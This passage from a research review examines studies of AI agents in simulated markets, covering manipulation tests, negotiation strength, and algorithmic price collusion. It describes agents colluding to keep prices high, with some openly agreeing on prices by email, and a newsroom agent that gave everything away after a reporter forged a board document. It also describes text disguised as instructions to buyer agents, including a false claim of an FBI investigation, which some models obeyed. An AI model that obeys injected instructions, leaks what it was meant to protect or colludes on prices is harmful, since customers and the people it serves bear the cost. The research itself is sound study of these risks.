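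Bansal and colleagues tested manipulation by giving some businesses dishonest descriptions. One version claimed false credentials such as a Michelin listing, another cited 50,000 satisfied customers, and another warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two more contained text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent, and the stronger one said that rival restaurants were under FBI investigation. They ran each condition five times and counted the payments that reached the dishonest business, out of a possible three.

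Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, although the stronger fake instructions won an average of 1.6 payments from Gemini in the restaurant market. Fake instructions often won all the payments from GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, and ordinary persuasion won some.

In the newsroom, the same model, Sonnet 4.5, gave everything away after a reporter forged a board document. Several differences could explain why it resisted manipulation in the marketplace but not there. The restaurants' tricks were fixed texts, whereas the reporters could see what failed and try something else. The newsroom agent also dealt with the same people for days as messages accumulated in its memory, and it was meant to please its customers, while the marketplace agent had orders to find the lowest price. These explanations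 are plausible, but they all came after the result, a habit Pashler and Harris warned about. Someone could test the first by letting a person or another agent rewrite the restaurant descriptions after each failure.

The marketplace also shows why the prediction needs a comparison group. Even without manipulation, customers' total utility fell when the directory returned 100 results instead of three: by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also favoured whichever offer arrived first, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. An experimenter who looked only at wasted money might mistake these losses for gullibility. Bansal and colleagues used honest descriptions as a control, which prevents that mistake.

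The claim held for weaker models that faced prepared texts and for Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5 that faced determined people, but it failed for Sonnet 4.5 in the marketplace. Anthropic's explanation, friendliness, is untested in both settings because neither included a comparison of a friendlier and a less friendly version of the same model.

### Stronger models and better deals

In Project Deal, Claude Opus 4.5 got better prices than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 when both bargained for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also reports that sales from an Opus agent to a Haiku agent averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus, though the goods in the two groups may have differed. To test the general claim that the stronger model gets the better deal, researchers need two agents that bargain over the same thing and a ranking of the models fixed in advance. Without that ranking,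 they could always call the model that earned more the stronger one, and the claim could never fail.

A model's size is a poor guide to how well it does. In the marketplace, GPT-OSS-20B secured more value for restaurant customers than GPT-4o did, and Qwen3-4B came close to GPT-4o with contractors. The older Qwen3-14B, more than three times as large as Qwen3-4B, often stopped before paying or bought without comparing. Release date is no better a guide, since Opus 4.8 paid its simulated wholesalers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 had. But none of these tests had two models haggle with each other, so they are only indirect evidence about the claim.

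Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put different models in direct competition. Lee took the cheapest model from each of four companies, to keep them close in scale and cost, and had them sell similar products. The sellers each posted a price every round and could not communicate. In mixed markets the profits always ranked in the same order, with DeepSeek first, then Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened with the highest price, and its rivals settled a few cents below it. Once the market was stable, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five.

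Opening with a high price costs a model money in Lee's markets but seems to have helped in Project Deal. There, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers competed for it, while a Haiku agent selling the same ruby asked $40 and accepted $35. A high opening price helps a seller with a unique item and hurts a seller whose rivals offer nearly the same thing. Part of Opus's advantage may therefore come from how it opens a negotiation, which would not carry over to every market.

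Instructions can also affect which agent earns more when both run the same model. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 with slightly different prompts competed on price. The copy whose prompt mentioned that lower prices sell more goods earned more than its rival. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect.

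The claim failed as a rule for all markets, but it held when the two models came from the same family, differed clearly in capability and haggled over particular goods. The evidence for this narrower version still comes mainly from Project Deal, and the studies above change too much of the setup to confirm it. The wider literature on negotiating agents, including the work of Imas, Lee and Misra that Anthropic cites, may contain a closer match.

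Researchers could run a better test by selling each of 50 second-hand items twice to the same simulated buyer, once with the strong model as seller and once with the weak one. They would need to use models from a company other than Anthropic, choose the stronger one by an existing benchmark, and say in advance how large a price gap they expect.

### Competing agents and high prices

In Vending-Bench Arena, agents emailed one another and agreed on prices. Economists who study pricing software usually look instead for prices that stay above the competitive level, whether or not there was an agreement. A study can find one without the other, so a researcher has to choose which to test for before claiming to repeat the Arena result.

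Fish and colleagues studied the second kind. Two agents each sold one product for 300 rounds. After each round they saw both prices and their own sales and profit, but they could not exchange messages and did not know the formula for demand. With a production cost of 1, the share of customers who buy from seller i is

q_i = exp((2 − p_i) / 0.25) / (1 + Σ_j exp((2 − p_j) / 0.25))

and the seller's profit is (p_i − 1) × q_i. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. In this market the competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, is 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92.

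In Lee's version with four sellers, each seller has a strong incentive to undercut the others. If all four charge 2.05, the price a single owner would choose, each earns 0.20 a round, compared with 0.08 at the competitive price of 1.33. If one cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns 0.08.

Fish and colleagues did 21 runs of GPT-4 with each of two prompts. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit. The first added that it should avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the second that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, and profits there came close to what a monopolist would earn.

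They also ran a causal test, which few agent studies do. They reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced the agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039, about 5% of the markup a single owner would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. When the team repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt, the average price was 1.79.

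Four other groups have tested the claim on different models or markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) followed the original design with DeepSeek-V3.1, for about $100 in total. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used models based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied the number of sellers, their patience and their information. Lee used four sellers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used a market of five seller agents and five buyer agents, in which a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price.

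| Study | Sellers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 | 2 | Above the competitive price with both prompts |
| Garra, profitability prompt | 2 | Above it in 16 of 21 runs |
| Garra, undercutting prompt | 2 | Above it in 6 of 21 runs |
| Keppo and colleagues, patient sellers | 2 | 22% above it |
| Keppo and colleagues, short-sighted sellers | 2 | About 0% above it |
| Keppo and colleagues, patient sellers | 5 | 3% above it |
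| Lee, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 79% of the possible gain from high prices |
| Lee, DeepSeek | 4 | 24% of the possible gain |
| Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 5 | Average trade at 90.52, competitive price 90 |

Garra's study is the closest to a direct replication. It reproduced the effect of the prompt (p = 0.00006) but not the price levels. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price fell below the competitive price, whereas GPT-4's average had stayed above it. The results support the claim that prompt wording affects prices, but not the claim that both prompts produce high prices.

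The other studies disagree about when prices stay high. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion weakened when the number of sellers rose from three to four and nearly disappeared with five, as economic theory predicts, yet four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in Lee's markets kept most of the gain from collusion. Keppo and colleagues also found that sellers with short horizons competed normally. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that profit now is better than profit later, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents were still told to maximize profit over many periods, so the instruction may have been too mild to make them short-sighted.

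Lee's results for GPT show how much depends on the definition of failure. Lee measures collusion with an index based on average profit π:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π_N is the profit at the competitive price and π_M the profit at the price a single owner would set. Markets made up only of GPT-5 nano captured none of the possible gain, which looks like healthy competition. In fact their prices had drifted so high that customers stopped buying. By the demand formula, four sellers who all charge about 2.71 earn the same 0.08 as four who charge 1.33, so the index is zero in both cases while customers pay twice as much in one of them. Lee therefore reports a price index as well. A researcher who waited to see the data before choosing between the two could report either verdict.

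Auctions gave mixed results. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Bidders kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stressed the benefit of low bids, and 0.6% when it stressed the chance of winning. Agrawal and colleagues let sellers in their market message one another in some sessions. Sellers who could do so asked for higher prices, and their reasoning showed more signs of coordination when graded by a model. But the average trade price was 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without, and sellers earned 451 in total with messages and 613 without. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons. The sellers seem to have tried to form a cartel without much success.

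### Agreement that proves little

One condition in the double auction looks like strong support for the Arena result, because two unrelated teams put competing agents under pressure and got high prices. Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the chief executive warning sellers that they would be decommissioned if they did not maintain healthy margins. The average trade price rose from 90.52 to 96.26, and the error ranges did not come close to overlapping. Andon Labs' prompts had also pushed agents hard to make a profit, at least once with a threat of shutdown.

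But the chief executive also wrote in the message that management "tracks the average price point of your closed trades". A seller that obeys will ask for a high price, without any agreement and without even looking at its rivals, and five sellers doing this will look like a cartel. The profits fit this explanation, because a successful cartel should earn more, but the sellers' total profit was 378 with the message and 451 without it, although the error margins overlap. Dividing each total by the average profit per trade suggests that the sellers closed roughly 23 trades with the message and 43 without it.

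The condition also fails Nosek and Errington's test. If the threatened sellers had kept their prices low, most people would have concluded that the model ignored its instructions, not that agents don't collude. To make the result informative, Agrawal and colleagues could give the same message to sellers who can't see their rivals' prices or messages. If trades still average 96, the message alone produces the high price. If the price drops back towards 90, the high price depends on sellers seeing one another's prices or messages.

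A test can still be informative when its prompt asks for profit. Keppo and colleagues told all their sellers to maximize profit, and the short-sighted ones priced competitively anyway, so the instruction did not rule out a result that would count against the claim.

The claim that agents keep prices above the competitive level without communicating has the best independent support of the three, but whether it holds depends on conditions such as the model, the wording of the prompt and how far ahead the sellers look. Evidence conflicts on whether the number of sellers matters. Garra found that warning the agents against collusion in the prompt lowered prices only partly, but charging them expected damages for high prices brought results under the profitability prompt close to the competitive level. The claim that agents openly agree on prices has much less independent support. Many models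 have done so in Andon Labs' simulations, but in Agrawal and colleagues' market, the agents that could talk tried to coordinate and barely moved the price.
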